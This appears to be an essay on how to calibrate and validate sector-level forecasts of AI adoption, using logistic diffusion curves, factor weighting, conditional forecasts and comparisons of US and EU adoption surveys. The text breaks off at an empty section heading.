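# Testing sector-by-sector forecasts of transformative AI adoption: calibration and validation

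## What a sector adoption forecast claims and what testing it means

A sector adoption forecast estimates how soon a new technology will be widely used in one part of the economy compared with others. A forecaster might expect software companies to rely on an AI system years before construction firms do, because software companies already work digitally and have rivals who will use the system if they don't. Governments want such estimates to plan retraining or new rules, and companies want them to decide how early to invest.

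Testing a forecast means comparing it with what happened. The meteorologists' guide *Forecast verification* likens a forecast to an experiment, which isn't complete until its outcome is known. People who forecast adoption may wait ten years for an outcome, while weather forecasters learn theirs the next day, and they must first agree on what counts as adoption.

### The terms

*Transformative AI* means AI with effects on society comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky introduced the definition in 2016, according to *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"*. A system that could do most desk work more cheaply than people would probably qualify, but a better spam filter would not. Because the definition depends on effects, nobody can confirm that a system meets it until those effects have occurred.

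*Diffusion* is the process by which people and firms take up a new technology or replace an older one with it. The classic example is the spread of hybrid seed corn across American farms from the 1930s. Hall (2004) points out in *Innovation and Diffusion* that a potential adopter is choosing between adopting now and adopting later. Most of the cost comes at the start and cannot be recovered, while the benefits are uncertain and arrive over years, so waiting has value. Firms in two sectors can therefore agree that a technology is useful and still adopt it a decade apart.

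An *adoption threshold* is the level of a stated measure at which a sector counts as having adopted AI, such as half of its firms using it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, based on the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which collects data on firms' AI use every two weeks. That is well below a threshold of half of all firms, although the share was already 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

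### The logistic curve

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The simplest formula with that shape is the logistic curve, given here in the notation of *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023), with A(t) for the share of potential users who have adopted by time t:

A(t) = L / (1 + exp(−a(t − t₀)))

L is the *ceiling*, the share that adoption finally reaches. The *midpoint* t₀ is the date at which adoption stands at half the ceiling and is rising fastest. The *growth rate* a sets how steep the curve is. Early on, adoption multiplies by about exp(a) each year, so a growth rate of 0.25 means a rise of some 28% a year and a growth rate of 0.8 means more than a doubling. Solving the formula for time gives the date at which a sector crosses a threshold θ, provided that θ is below the ceiling:

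t = t₀ + (1/a) · ln(θ / (L − θ))

"Faster adoption" can mean an earlier start, a steeper rise or a higher final level, and a forecaster who does not say which can claim to have been right whatever happens. For example, two hypothetical sectors in which every firm eventually adopts could have growth rates of 0.25 and 0.8, with midpoints in 2032 and 2031 respectively. Adoption reaches 10% in the first sector in 2023, five years before the second, but it reaches 50% in the second sector a year before the first. If the second sector's ceiling were 45%, it would never reach 50%.

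Economists have worked with these parameters since Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to the use of hybrid seed in different parts of the United States. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020) describes how Griliches reduced the history of each of 132 farming districts to a starting date (when hybrids covered 10% of the corn acreage), a slope and a ceiling. The starting dates ran from 1935 in parts of Iowa and Illinois to 1949 in parts of Alabama. Griliches explained the differences between districts with a few economic variables. Profitability accounted well for the slopes and fairly well for the ceilings, while the starting dates depended largely on when seed suppliers found it worthwhile to enter a district. The three parameters mostly moved together for hybrid corn, with the Corn Belt starting first, rising fastest and ending highest, but the logistic formula does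 not guarantee that they will do so for AI.

The diffusion curve summarizes how adoption has tended to proceed. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns against reading it as a cause or a law. To explain why one sector should adopt earlier than another, a forecaster needs a theory of how the sectors differ.

### A running example: *Decoding AI Diffusion*

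A *sector framework* is a set of factors for judging how fast a technology will spread in one sector compared with others. Hodak, Lakhani and Cheng (2025), in *Decoding AI Diffusion*, built one for transformative AI at Convergence Analysis, an organization that researches AI scenarios and governance. They drew its fifteen factors, grouped into five categories, from writing on transformative AI and from the spread of earlier digital technologies. A plus sign marks a factor they expect to speed diffusion when it is strong, and a minus sign marks one they expect to slow it.

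| Category | Factor | Sign | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological readiness | Digital maturity | + | Good data, IT systems and digital processes make adoption easier |
| | AI ecosystem density | + | Suitable AI tools and models are at hand |
| | Complementary technologies | − | A sector that depends on robots, sensors or networks must wait for them to mature |
| Workforce and human capital | Cultural resistance to change | − | Tradition, hierarchy and aversion to risk slow firms down |
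| | AI skills and expertise | + | Data scientists and AI-literate managers speed adoption, and a shortage holds it back |
| | Labor market dynamics | − | Strong worker representation can slow or alter adoption through bargaining |
| Investment | Private AI investment | + | Venture capital and corporate research pay for new applications |
| | Public AI investment | + | Subsidies and grants reduce the risk of trying |
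| | AI capital expenditures | + | The industry itself spends on computing and AI staff |
| Markets and competition | Market competitiveness | + | Rivalry forces firms to seek savings or an edge |
| | Sector economic health | + | Worker shortages and rising wages make automation more attractive |
| | Demand patterns | + | Growing demand, especially for AI features, draws investment |
| Regulation and oversight | Regulatory burden | − | Existing rules on other matters add compliance costs |
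| | Enforcement and oversight strength | − | Close scrutiny and severe penalties raise the perceived risk |
| | AI-specific regulations | − | New AI laws slow early adoption, though they may bring clarity later |

Hodak and colleagues apply the framework to two parts of finance. In high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, they expect AI to spread quickly and thoroughly. The firms were digital from the start, already spend heavily on AI, compete fiercely and employ the specialists they need. The main obstacle would be a regulatory requirement that firms be able to explain what their trading algorithms do. Hodak and colleagues expect AI to automate most of the labor, leaving people to set strategy and oversee risk.

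The forecast for retail banking is moderate, uneven adoption over a longer period. Customers want personalized digital services and banks keep investing in AI, but old IT systems, heavy regulation, a cautious culture and a smaller supply of AI skills slow adoption. AI would assist many customer advisers and automate back-office tasks, while core banking systems would change more slowly.

The framework gives the direction of each factor's effect but no weights, dates or probabilities. Hodak and colleagues call it qualitative and propose weighted indices as later work that could improve its predictive power. A reader can use it to rank two sectors when nearly all the factors favor the same one, as they do with trading firms and retail banks. If one sector has better data and the other has lighter regulation, the reader cannot rank them, because the framework does not show how much of one advantage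 is needed to offset the other.

A 1961 study by the economist Edwin Mansfield shows what weights add to a list of signs. It examined twelve industrial innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railroads. By Stokey's account, the time until half of the firms had adopted ranged from 0.9 to 15 years, with an average of 7.8. Mansfield estimated that an innovation's speed of adoption rose by 0.53 for each unit of relative profitability and fell by 0.27 for each unit of cost relative to the firms' assets. Four other factors, including the growth of industry sales, also had the expected sign, but none was statistically significant. A list of signs would not have distinguished these four from the first two. Mansfield's fit was nearly perfect, but it used six estimated numbers (the two weights and a constant for each industry) to describe twelve known outcomes, which is much easier than forecasting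 a thirteenth.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) scores industries on their opportunity to create value with AI, giving a weight of 0.15 to regulatory friction and 0.10 to the speed at which AI is spreading among competitors. Its documented procedure is meant to make the scores reproducible, so that any two analysts with the same data come within half a point of each other. Reproducible scores can still rest on the wrong weights, and a score for value creation is not tied to a date.

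Some of the factors in *Decoding AI Diffusion* also need to be specified more precisely before anyone can test them. An industry that spends heavily on AI computing and AI staff has to some extent adopted AI already, so using AI capital expenditures to predict adoption is nearly circular. "Sector economic health" sounds like a measure of prosperity, but the reason for its plus sign is a shortage of workers, so two analysts could score the same sector in opposite ways. The sign on AI-specific regulation may depend on the forecast horizon. Even digital maturity, the least controversial factor, is an imperfect predictor. OECD's *How do different sectors engage with AI* (2025) describes wood and paper manufacturing as fairly digital but low on its combined indicators of AI talent, innovation, exposure and use.

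### Other ways of comparing sectors

In the RAND report *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Sectoral Transformation*, Buenaventura, Shenk and colleagues (2025) place health care, finance, energy and transportation on a scale of AI capability. They find all four mostly at the lower levels, though some financial systems, notably in trading and risk management, are starting to show higher ones. These placements describe where the sectors stand now, and a forecast would also need a claim about how quickly each sector will move up the scale.

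To measure task exposure, researchers break occupations into tasks, judge which of them AI could affect, and add up the results by sector. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) cites an estimate that about 80% of jobs have at least a tenth of their tasks suited to large language models. Exposure measures only potential, so a highly exposed sector can still adopt late.

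### Three questions for a test

Suppose a forecaster predicts that the share of firms using some AI system will reach half in 2027 for information, 2029 for finance and 2034 for construction. The actual years turn out to be 2031, 2033 and 2038. Every date was four years too early, but the order of the sectors and the gaps between them were right, so whether the forecast was good depends on which of these is being tested.

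The forecast here orders the sectors perfectly. A forecast's ability to tell early adopters from late ones is called *discrimination*. For example, a forecaster who expects information firms to cross a threshold before construction firms has discriminated between them if they do. Hodak and colleagues' framework can already be tested this way, but the pair they work through is a weak test, because a random guess would be right half the time and few people would have expected retail banks to adopt before trading firms. *Forecast verification* gives the similar example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but of little use. Pairs on which informed people disagree would provide a stronger test.

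Each forecast date was four years early. A rival forecast of 2034 for all three sectors would have missed by three years, one year and four years, an average of 2.7. Its dates would have been closer on average, even though it doesn't predict which sector comes first. The rival forecast might well be more useful to a ministry deciding when to fund retraining, but an investor choosing between sectors would want the original.

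*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred threshold crossings, about seventy of them should occur. Suppose the forecaster above gave each of the three sectors a 90% chance of crossing its threshold by the year named, and all three crossed late. If the sectors were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss all three only once in a thousand times. If the forecaster had instead given 30% for the same dates, three misses would be unremarkable, with a chance of about one in three.

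Statisticians who model the time until an event, such as a patient's death, assess discrimination and calibration separately for the same reason. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) notes that attempts to improve a model's calibration have often worsened its ranking, and offers a way to correct the probabilities afterwards without changing the ranking. A framework that ranks sectors well but predicts adoption four years too early could be worth correcting in a similar way. Hodak and colleagues give neither dates nor probabilities, so until someone supplies them, a tester can check only whether their framework puts the sectors in the right order.

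## Turning sector scores into dated probabilities

A list of factors doesn't include dates or probabilities. To produce them, a forecaster chooses the sectors, defines the adoption threshold, scores and weights the factors, converts the weighted scores into adoption curves, and assigns probabilities to the possible dates. The forecaster then publishes all of this before anyone knows the outcome, because each step involves a choice that someone could otherwise make afterwards to make the forecast look better.

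### Sectors and threshold

Forecasts are easiest to test when they use an official list of sectors, such as the 20 broad sectors into which US statistical agencies divide the economy, because existing surveys can supply the outcomes. A custom list may make more economic sense, but it can require new data. For example, Hodak and colleagues single out high-frequency trading, which has no category of its own in the official classification, so a tester would have to collect the adoption data. The choice of list also affects the result, because a forecaster who splits finance into five parts and leaves construction whole gets five easy comparisons between finance and construction instead of one.

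The threshold needs a number, a unit and an exact survey question. In the BTOS data behind *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the 18% of firms that used AI employed 32% of workers, so "half of the sector" could mean half of its firms or firms employing half of its workers. In November 2025, the Census Bureau also broadened its question from AI use in production to use in any business function. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) found that the gap between results from the old and new questions varies by industry, so the change could affect how sectors rank as well as their measured adoption rates.

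Half is a conventional threshold, but a forecaster can instead base the threshold on other evidence. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon counted an industry as having adopted smartphones once 2% of its job postings mentioned them. He chose 2% because job postings then agreed with a 2019 business survey on the technologies both covered.

### Scoring the factors

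A written scoring rule specifies what score each kind of evidence gets. Gupta and Kumar (2026) used such a rule in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* to estimate how exposed 236 US occupations are to AI agents, systems that carry out whole workflows without supervision. They searched 4,577 task descriptions for keywords and lowered a task's score when they found one, by 25% for a word such as "negotiate" and by 40% for a sign of physical work.

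Anyone can repeat the procedure and get the same scores, but the scores may still be wrong. The list of penalized terms included "negotiate" but left out "consult with clients," which describes personal contact just as much. When Gupta and Kumar tried a broader list, the number of penalized tasks rose from 632 to 1,142. Credit analysts, the top-ranked occupation, went from no penalized tasks to four out of eleven. Either list is defensible, so the forecaster has to choose one in advance.

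Factors such as cultural resistance to change need human judgment. A single judge is cheap and probably applies the same standard throughout, but nobody can tell whether another judge would agree. With several judges scoring independently, the forecaster can average out individual quirks and see which factors are ambiguous. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

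Two judges who use three scores equally often would agree a third of the time by chance. If they agree on 70% of sectors, kappa is 0.55, which is moderate. If agreement on a factor is much lower, the forecaster should write a clearer scoring rule or drop the factor. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* acknowledges that nobody has yet established how well judges agree on its judgment-based scores.

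Ideally the judges would not see current adoption figures. A judge who knows that information firms lead in AI use may well describe their culture as open to change for that reason.

### Setting the weights

Equal weights require no data and leave nothing to adjust later. They suit a framework in which every factor seems to matter but nobody has measured their relative importance. Their weakness is that they count overlapping factors twice. Including both private AI investment and AI capital expenditures, for example, may give AI spending more influence than the forecaster intends.

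Expert weights can correct for this and draw on knowledge of particular industries, but experts may overweight an obvious factor such as digital maturity, despite the exceptions the OECD found.

Weights can be fitted to data on past adoption, as Mansfield (1961) did for two weights in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*. Fitting weights for fifteen factors would need far more data. One past technology in 20 sectors gives only 20 outcomes from which to estimate fifteen weights and a constant.

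The forecaster must also decide how to combine the weighted scores. If they are added, a high score for data can offset a legal prohibition. The AITG index multiplies its scores, so one very low score pulls down the overall score, and then applies a further reduction where regulation rules out some uses. This reduction lowers the score for health care services by about a quarter.

### How free weights fit any outcome

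Suppose finance scores 9 out of 10 for digital maturity and 2 for lightness of regulation, while construction scores 3 and 7. Finance ranks above construction if digital maturity gets more than about 45% of the weight, and below it otherwise. A forecaster who chooses the weight after seeing the outcome can pick 60% or 30% to match it and give a plausible reason for either.

More factors make this easier. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, worked out how many orders of n items one can produce by changing the weights on d attributes:

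Q(n, d) = 2 · (S₀ + S₁ + … + S₍d−1₎)

Here S₀ is 1, and each later Sⱼ is the sum of all products of j different numbers chosen from 2, 3, …, n − 1. For four sectors and two factors, Q is 2 · (1 + 2 + 3) = 12, which is half of the 24 possible orders. With at least n − 1 factors, every order is possible, barring coincidences such as two sectors with identical scores. Fifteen factors can therefore reproduce any order of up to 16 sectors, including the reverse of the order that occurred.

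Cover's formula implies that, for 20 sectors, varying the weights on 15 factors can produce about one in seven of all possible rankings. If the forecaster first averages the factors into five category scores, the share drops to about one in 35 billion. Cover allowed negative weights, which would reverse a factor's expected effect. A forecaster who keeps the signs fixed has less freedom, because a sector can never rank above another that does better on every factor. But few sectors will do worse than another on all 15 factors, and an approximate match is usually enough to claim success.

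A reader can check how much a published ranking depends on its weights. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2018) defines a ranking's stability as the share of all possible weightings that produce it. Asudeh and colleagues examined a ranking of computer science departments that combines two citation measures with a single adjustable weight. Moving that weight from 0 to 1 produced 336 different rankings of the top 100 departments, and even the most stable ranking came from only 2% of the possible weightings. They note that low stability may suggest that someone chose the weights to get a particular result.

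Requiring all 100 departments to keep the same position is a strict test, but a sector forecaster could test pairs of sectors instead. If information comes before construction under 98% of reasonable weightings, the framework supports a real prediction about that pair, but if finance comes before health care under only 55%, that order depends mostly on the choice of weights.

### From scores to dates

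The logistic formula becomes easier to use when adoption is expressed as log-odds. For a share A, the log-odds are ln(A / (1 − A)), which is zero at 50% and negative below it. If the ceiling is 100%, the log-odds rise in a straight line:

ln(A / (1 − A)) = k · (t − t₀)

Here k is the growth rate, written a in the earlier formula, and t₀ is the midpoint. Two sectors with the same k follow parallel lines, so the later one reaches every level a fixed number of years after the earlier one:

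lag = (log-odds of the leading sector − log-odds of the trailing sector) / k

For any other shared ceiling L, the same formula holds with A / L in place of A.

If two sectors are now at 20% and 5%, their log-odds are −1.39 and −2.94, a difference of 1.56. Going from 10% to 90% raises the log-odds by 4.39, so if that takes 15 years, k is 4.39 / 15, or about 0.29.

| Time from 10% to 90% | k | Sector at 20% reaches half in | Sector at 5% reaches half in | Lag |
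|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.29 | 4.7 years | 10.0 years | 5.3 years |
| 8 years | 0.55 | 2.5 years | 5.4 years | 2.8 years |

The sectors are in the same order in both rows, but the waiting times differ between rows by a factor of nearly two. Present levels are enough to rank these sectors, but predicting dates for them also requires the growth rate.

Estimates of k vary widely. Arnon combined the adoption curves of personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing to assume that firms will almost fully incorporate generative AI within about fifteen years, which is roughly in line with the first row. Gupta and Kumar obtained 0.25 from nine years of a McKinsey survey on AI use and 0.13 from the share of job postings that mention AI. They also derived 2.1 from a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI agents will go from under 5% of business applications in 2025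 to 40% by the end of 2026. They calculated this as the logarithm of an eightfold rise, but on a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling, going from 5% to 40% in a year requires a k of about 2.5. Raising k from 0.13 to 2.1 shortens the time from 10% to 90% adoption from 34 years to two.

Gupta and Kumar tested how much this matters by recalculating their results for slow, medium and fast growth. The share of San Francisco Bay Area occupations that pass their moderate-risk threshold in 2027 was 2.5%, 70.8% and 87.3%, respectively. They stress that the Bay Area never fell behind Seattle or New York in any scenario. However, they had given it the earliest midpoint, the fastest growth and the highest ceiling every time, so no other order was possible.

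The worked example has a similar limitation. With measured starting levels and one growth rate for all sectors, it forecasts that sectors will keep their present order, regardless of their factor scores. This simple rival forecast is called the *persistence baseline*. A framework can improve on this baseline only if the scores change something else, such as each sector's growth rate.

For example, a forecaster might use a k of 0.29 for a sector with an average score, multiplying it by 1.25 for each standard deviation above the average and dividing it by 1.25 for each one below. If the sector at 5% scores one standard deviation above average and the sector at 20% scores one below, they reach half in 8.0 and 5.9 years, and the lag between them shrinks from 5.3 years to 2.1. The factor of 1.25 is hypothetical, and a forecaster would have to estimate it from earlier technologies or justify it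 as a judgment. If it were much larger, the trailing sector would overtake the leading one.

The spread of hybrid corn suggests that growth rates and ceilings normally differ. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that by 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt, but had leveled off at 30% to 60% in western Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas. Griliches added that a ceiling can move when the technology improves, which seems at least as likely for AI as it was for corn. If the ceiling in the worked example were 60% instead of 100%, the two sectors would need 7.9 and 13.7 years at the slower pace to reach half of all firms.

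### From one date to a distribution

A single date is almost certain to be wrong, but a forecaster can use a probability distribution to show how wrong they expect to be. The simplest way to build one is to run the calculation for several growth rates and give each rate a probability.

Suppose the forecaster gives a 25% chance that going from 10% to 90% takes 8 years, a 50% chance that it takes 15 and a 25% chance that it takes 25. The sector at 20% then reaches half in 2.5, 4.7 or 7.9 years, and the sector at 5% in 5.4, 10 or 16.8 years. Suppose also that each sector has a 10% chance of a ceiling below half, so that it never reaches half. The chance of reaching half within six years is then 0.9 × 0.75, or about 68%, for the sector at 20% and 0.9 × 0.25, or about 23%, for the sector at 5%.

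Forecasters can easily forget the chance of never crossing, because a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling crosses every threshold eventually. This distribution also overstates how certain the order is. Whenever both sectors cross, the one at 20% crosses first, because they share a growth rate in every case. But the sector at 5% would cross first if it needed less than seven years to go from 10% to 90% while the other needed 15. The forecaster should let each sector's growth rate vary around the common one, preferably by as much as sectors' rates varied for past technologies.

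### Conditional forecasts

So far the calculation assumes that the technology already exists. Transformative AI may not exist yet, so a forecast of when hospitals or builders will use it depends on both AI research and the sector. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate the first appearance of a capability from its operational deployment and from its measurable effects on society. They point out that a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

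A *conditional forecast* holds only if a stated condition comes about. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance that half of accounting firms will use an AI system that can complete a company's annual accounts without help within eight years of its release. The forecaster states the probability of the release separately. The two combine as follows:

P(crossing by year t) = sum over years c of P(release in year c) × P(delay of at most t − c years)

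Say the release has a 50% chance of coming in 2028, a 30% chance of coming in 2032 and a 20% chance of not coming before 2040. If the chance of crossing is 30% within four years of release and 70% within eight, the chance of crossing by 2036 is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 44%.

Forecasting the release date and the delay separately shows where an error came from. If a forecaster expects a release in 2028 and a six-year delay, the forecast date is 2034. If the release comes in 2032 and the sector crosses the threshold in 2038, the forecaster was four years off about AI research but exactly right about the sector. If the release comes in 2032 and the sector crosses in 2034, the date is right only because the release came four years later than expected and the delay was four years shorter.

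Griliches likewise separated when hybrid corn became available from how quickly farmers adopted it. Good hybrids reached the Corn Belt in the early 1930s but the South only in the mid-1940s, and he warned against blaming southern farmers for being slow to plant seed that did not yet exist for their land. His starting dates, set at 10% of the acreage, are themselves a measure of adoption, but he checked them against the years when hybrids first clearly outperformed older varieties in field trials. The two orderings had a rank correlation of 0.93. An AI forecaster also needs a way to date the condition independently of adoption, such as a named test that a system on sale must pass. "Transformative AI arrives" won't work as a condition, because its definition already includes the effects of widespread adoption.

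If the condition never comes about, the delay forecast has no outcome and counts as neither right nor wrong. Three other things can still be scored:

- The probability of the release. A forecaster who gave it an 80% chance by 2040 was on the wrong side.
- The combined forecast. The 44% chance of crossing by 2036 has an outcome whether or not the release happens.
- Delay forecasts for lesser capabilities that did arrive, such as a system that prepares accounts for a human to check.

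A forecaster who publishes only conditional forecasts with unlikely conditions can hardly ever be wrong, so a track record should also list the forecasts whose conditions were never met. The combined forecast should also include the possibility that a sector crosses the threshold with weaker systems, without needing the capability in question.

This separation is imperfect because the formula uses the same delay whenever the release comes, although a sector that has had four more years to digitize may adopt AI faster. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that very capable AI might help with its own deployment, in which case delays measured on earlier systems would be too long. A forecast conditional on a law or policy does not show what that law or policy would cause. Legislators may regulate AI mainly in sectors where it is already spreading, so adoption could be high where the law applies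 even if the law slows it down.

### Freezing and publishing

The forecaster can now fix the sector list, the survey question and threshold, the scoring rules and scores, the weights, the formula, the probabilities and the day of scoring in one dated document. It should also specify what happens if the survey changes its question or a condition is never met. Depositing the document in a public archive with a timestamp is enough to prove that it predates the results. To keep the contents private for a while, the forecaster can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text that would no longer match if anyone altered it.

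Gupta and Kumar did part of this. For 2023–2024 they found practically no relation between their exposure scores and changes in employment (rank correlation −0.04). They predicted that the correlation would fall below −0.15 in the next year's figures, due in May 2026, and promised to report the result either way. The prediction names a data source, a statistic and a cutoff, so readers can tell whether it failed. But it gives no probability, and it concerns employment, which can fall for many reasons besides AI. If the prediction failed, that would not show whether the adoption curves were wrong or adoption had little effect on jobs.

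A forecaster could still publish ten versions with different weights and later cite the most accurate one. The document should therefore name one version as the main forecast. The forecaster can update it as new data arrive, provided that each update is dated and the earlier versions stay public.

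## Choosing the adoption measure that decides the outcome

A forecast that half of US businesses would use AI by the end of September 2026 would have been right by one measure and wrong by another. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service that month. The payment data come from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, and describe its customers. In the BTOS, which samples employers across the economy, 24.6% of firms reported using AI in the two weeks to October 4, according to the Census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. A forecaster who predicts "adoption" without naming a data series can choose between the two afterwards.

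### Four surveys

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three US surveys: the BTOS, the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), which covers individuals, and the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), which covers executives. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates the main European source, a yearly survey of enterprises in 32 countries.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Weighting | Result |
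|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | About 20,000 US firms every two weeks | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Every firm counts equally | 18% in December 2025, 25.0% in the two weeks to November 1, 2026 |
| RPS | 5,000 to 6,000 people in the US each quarter | Generative AI for one's job | Every worker counts equally | 41% in November 2025 |
| SBU | 1,032 US executives | Any of seven AI technologies at the firm | Firms count by number of employees | 78% in November 2025 |
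| Eurostat | Firms with at least 10 employees | Any of eight AI technologies, for any business purpose | Every firm counts equally | Roughly a fifth of EU firms |

The European figure is an estimate based on the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). About 4% of EU firms used AI in production, and these firms made up about 21% of all firms using AI, which implies that about 19% of EU firms used AI.

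Weighting explains some of the difference between 18% and 78%. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI more than small firms do. Allen thinks that differences in samples and units are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. However, weighting the BTOS by employment raises its figure only to 32%. Even among firms with at least 250 employees, just 37% reported using AI in the spring of 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), so no reweighting of the size groups could produce 78%. Counting every firm in the SBU sample equally lowers its figure only to 69%.

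Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the questions and the people answering them. The SBU list includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, which may remind executives of systems they would not have thought of as AI. For text generation with large language models alone, the SBU result is 54%. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI. A McKinsey survey produced an even higher figure, 88% of firms, but Baily, Byrne and colleagues describe it in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* as a convenience sample with many large corporations.

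The surveys agree much better on the order of sectors. These are Allen's figures for late 2025, with the two for manufacturing calculated from the changes he reports:

| Sector | Firms using AI (BTOS) | Workers using generative AI (RPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
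| Manufacturing | 12% | 40% |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | 21% |

Of the 21 pairs of sectors, 20 are in the same order in both columns. The exception is finance and professional services, which are one point apart in the RPS. A test of the forecast order would therefore have given almost the same result with either survey. But four of the seven sectors had passed 50% adoption in the RPS and none had in the BTOS, so a test of the forecast dates would have given very different results depending on the survey.

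The BTOS is usually the better choice for US sectors because its sample is larger. EIG puts the standard errors of BTOS sector estimates at about 1 to 3 percentage points. A sector that employs 2% of workers would have at most about 110 respondents in the RPS, which would give a standard error of nearly 5 points. The RPS is better if the forecast is about workers, for example when a ministry wants to know how many people need training.

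### Any use and deep use

A firm counts as an adopter in the BTOS if it used AI for any purpose in the past two weeks. A law firm that tried a chatbot for one advertisement counts as much as one that drafts all its contracts with AI.

The Census Bureau measured depth of adoption in a supplement to the BTOS that covered 15 business functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function and that 57% of those firms used it in three or fewer, so about 8% of all firms used it in more than three. The most common function was sales and marketing. Workers used AI in 23% of firms, a higher share because employees sometimes use AI where the firm itself has not adopted it.

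Surveys of people show a similar difference. In the RPS, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, and 35% had done so in the previous week, but only 12% used it daily. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup survey from the same quarter in which half of workers had used AI at work and 13% used it daily.

Choosing daily use rather than any use as the adoption measure can shift a forecast by years. With a growth rate k of 0.5 and a ceiling of 100%, the share of workers who use generative AI at all would rise from 41% to 50% in about nine months, while the share who use it daily would take about four years to rise from 12% to 50%.

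Deep use is closer to what a forecast of transformative AI predicts, since transformative AI is defined by its effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. A forecaster who expected AI to transform these firms could cite the 69% as a success, even though very little had changed.

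Deep measures appear less often. The Census Bureau publishes the basic adoption rate every two weeks, but it ran its supplement from November 2025 to February 2026. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) reports that the Bureau wants to repeat the supplement and may publish such data more than once a year. Until then, a forecaster can set one threshold that provides frequent evidence, such as half of firms using AI for any purpose, and a more relevant one, such as a quarter using it in more than three functions.

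### How the BTOS changed its question

From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services." The Bureau chose this narrow wording to capture substantial use and leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. In the collection that began on November 17, 2025, it replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions," and measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17%.

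Hardly any of this increase was real growth. The old series had risen by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, a pace that would add less than a point in two months. The rest came from firms that already used AI in marketing, administration or finance and could now report it. European data show that the old question could miss a lot of AI use. The St. Louis Fed reports that among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales and 31% for organizing business processes, compared with 21% for production.

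Several early papers took the low BTOS figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms. In September 2025, the investment company Apollo published a chart of BTOS data that seemed to show AI use declining at large firms. Willison (2026) updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, AI use had risen from around 12% under the old wording to around 30% by February 2026 and 40.7% by October. The increase from 12% to 30% reflects both growth and the change in wording, while the later increase is growth measured with a single question.

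Converting old figures into new ones with a factor from another survey can produce large errors, as the European data show. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it for production. The St. Louis Fed calculates from that relationship that the 10% of US firms using AI in production in October 2025 should have corresponded to 45% using it for any purpose. The share measured with the new question was 17%. One likely reason for the gap is that Eurostat shows firms a list of eight technologies, while the BTOS has a single general question with a few examples.

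### What the change did to a sector comparison

Among the five large industries that Allen examined, the new wording raised measured adoption least in relative terms in professional services, by 47% (10.6 percentage points), and most in manufacturing, by 159% (7.5 points). These figures imply that adoption under the old wording was about 22.6% in professional services (10.6 / 0.47) and about 4.7% in manufacturing (7.5 / 1.59).

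| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services | 22.6% | 33.2% |
| Manufacturing | 4.7% | 12.2% |
| Ratio | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Gap | 17.8 points | 20.9 points |
| Lag at k = 0.5 | 3.5 years | 2.5 years |

The last row uses the lag formula from the previous section, with a ceiling of 100%. Manufacturing's lag seems to have shrunk by a year, although few manufacturers can have changed what they do that quickly. They may use AI more in their offices than on the factory floor, and the old question would not have counted the office use.

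A forecaster who had predicted that manufacturing would catch up could cite the ratio or the lag, and one who had predicted the opposite could cite the gap in points, but both would be describing the effect of a change in the questionnaire. That change would also shift forecasts of dates. At the same growth rate, the time until half of firms use AI falls from 2.5 years to 1.4 in professional services and from 6.0 years to 3.9 in manufacturing.

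The order of the two sectors stayed the same because they were so far apart. Sectors only a few points apart could easily change places if one of them used AI mainly outside production.

### The second change

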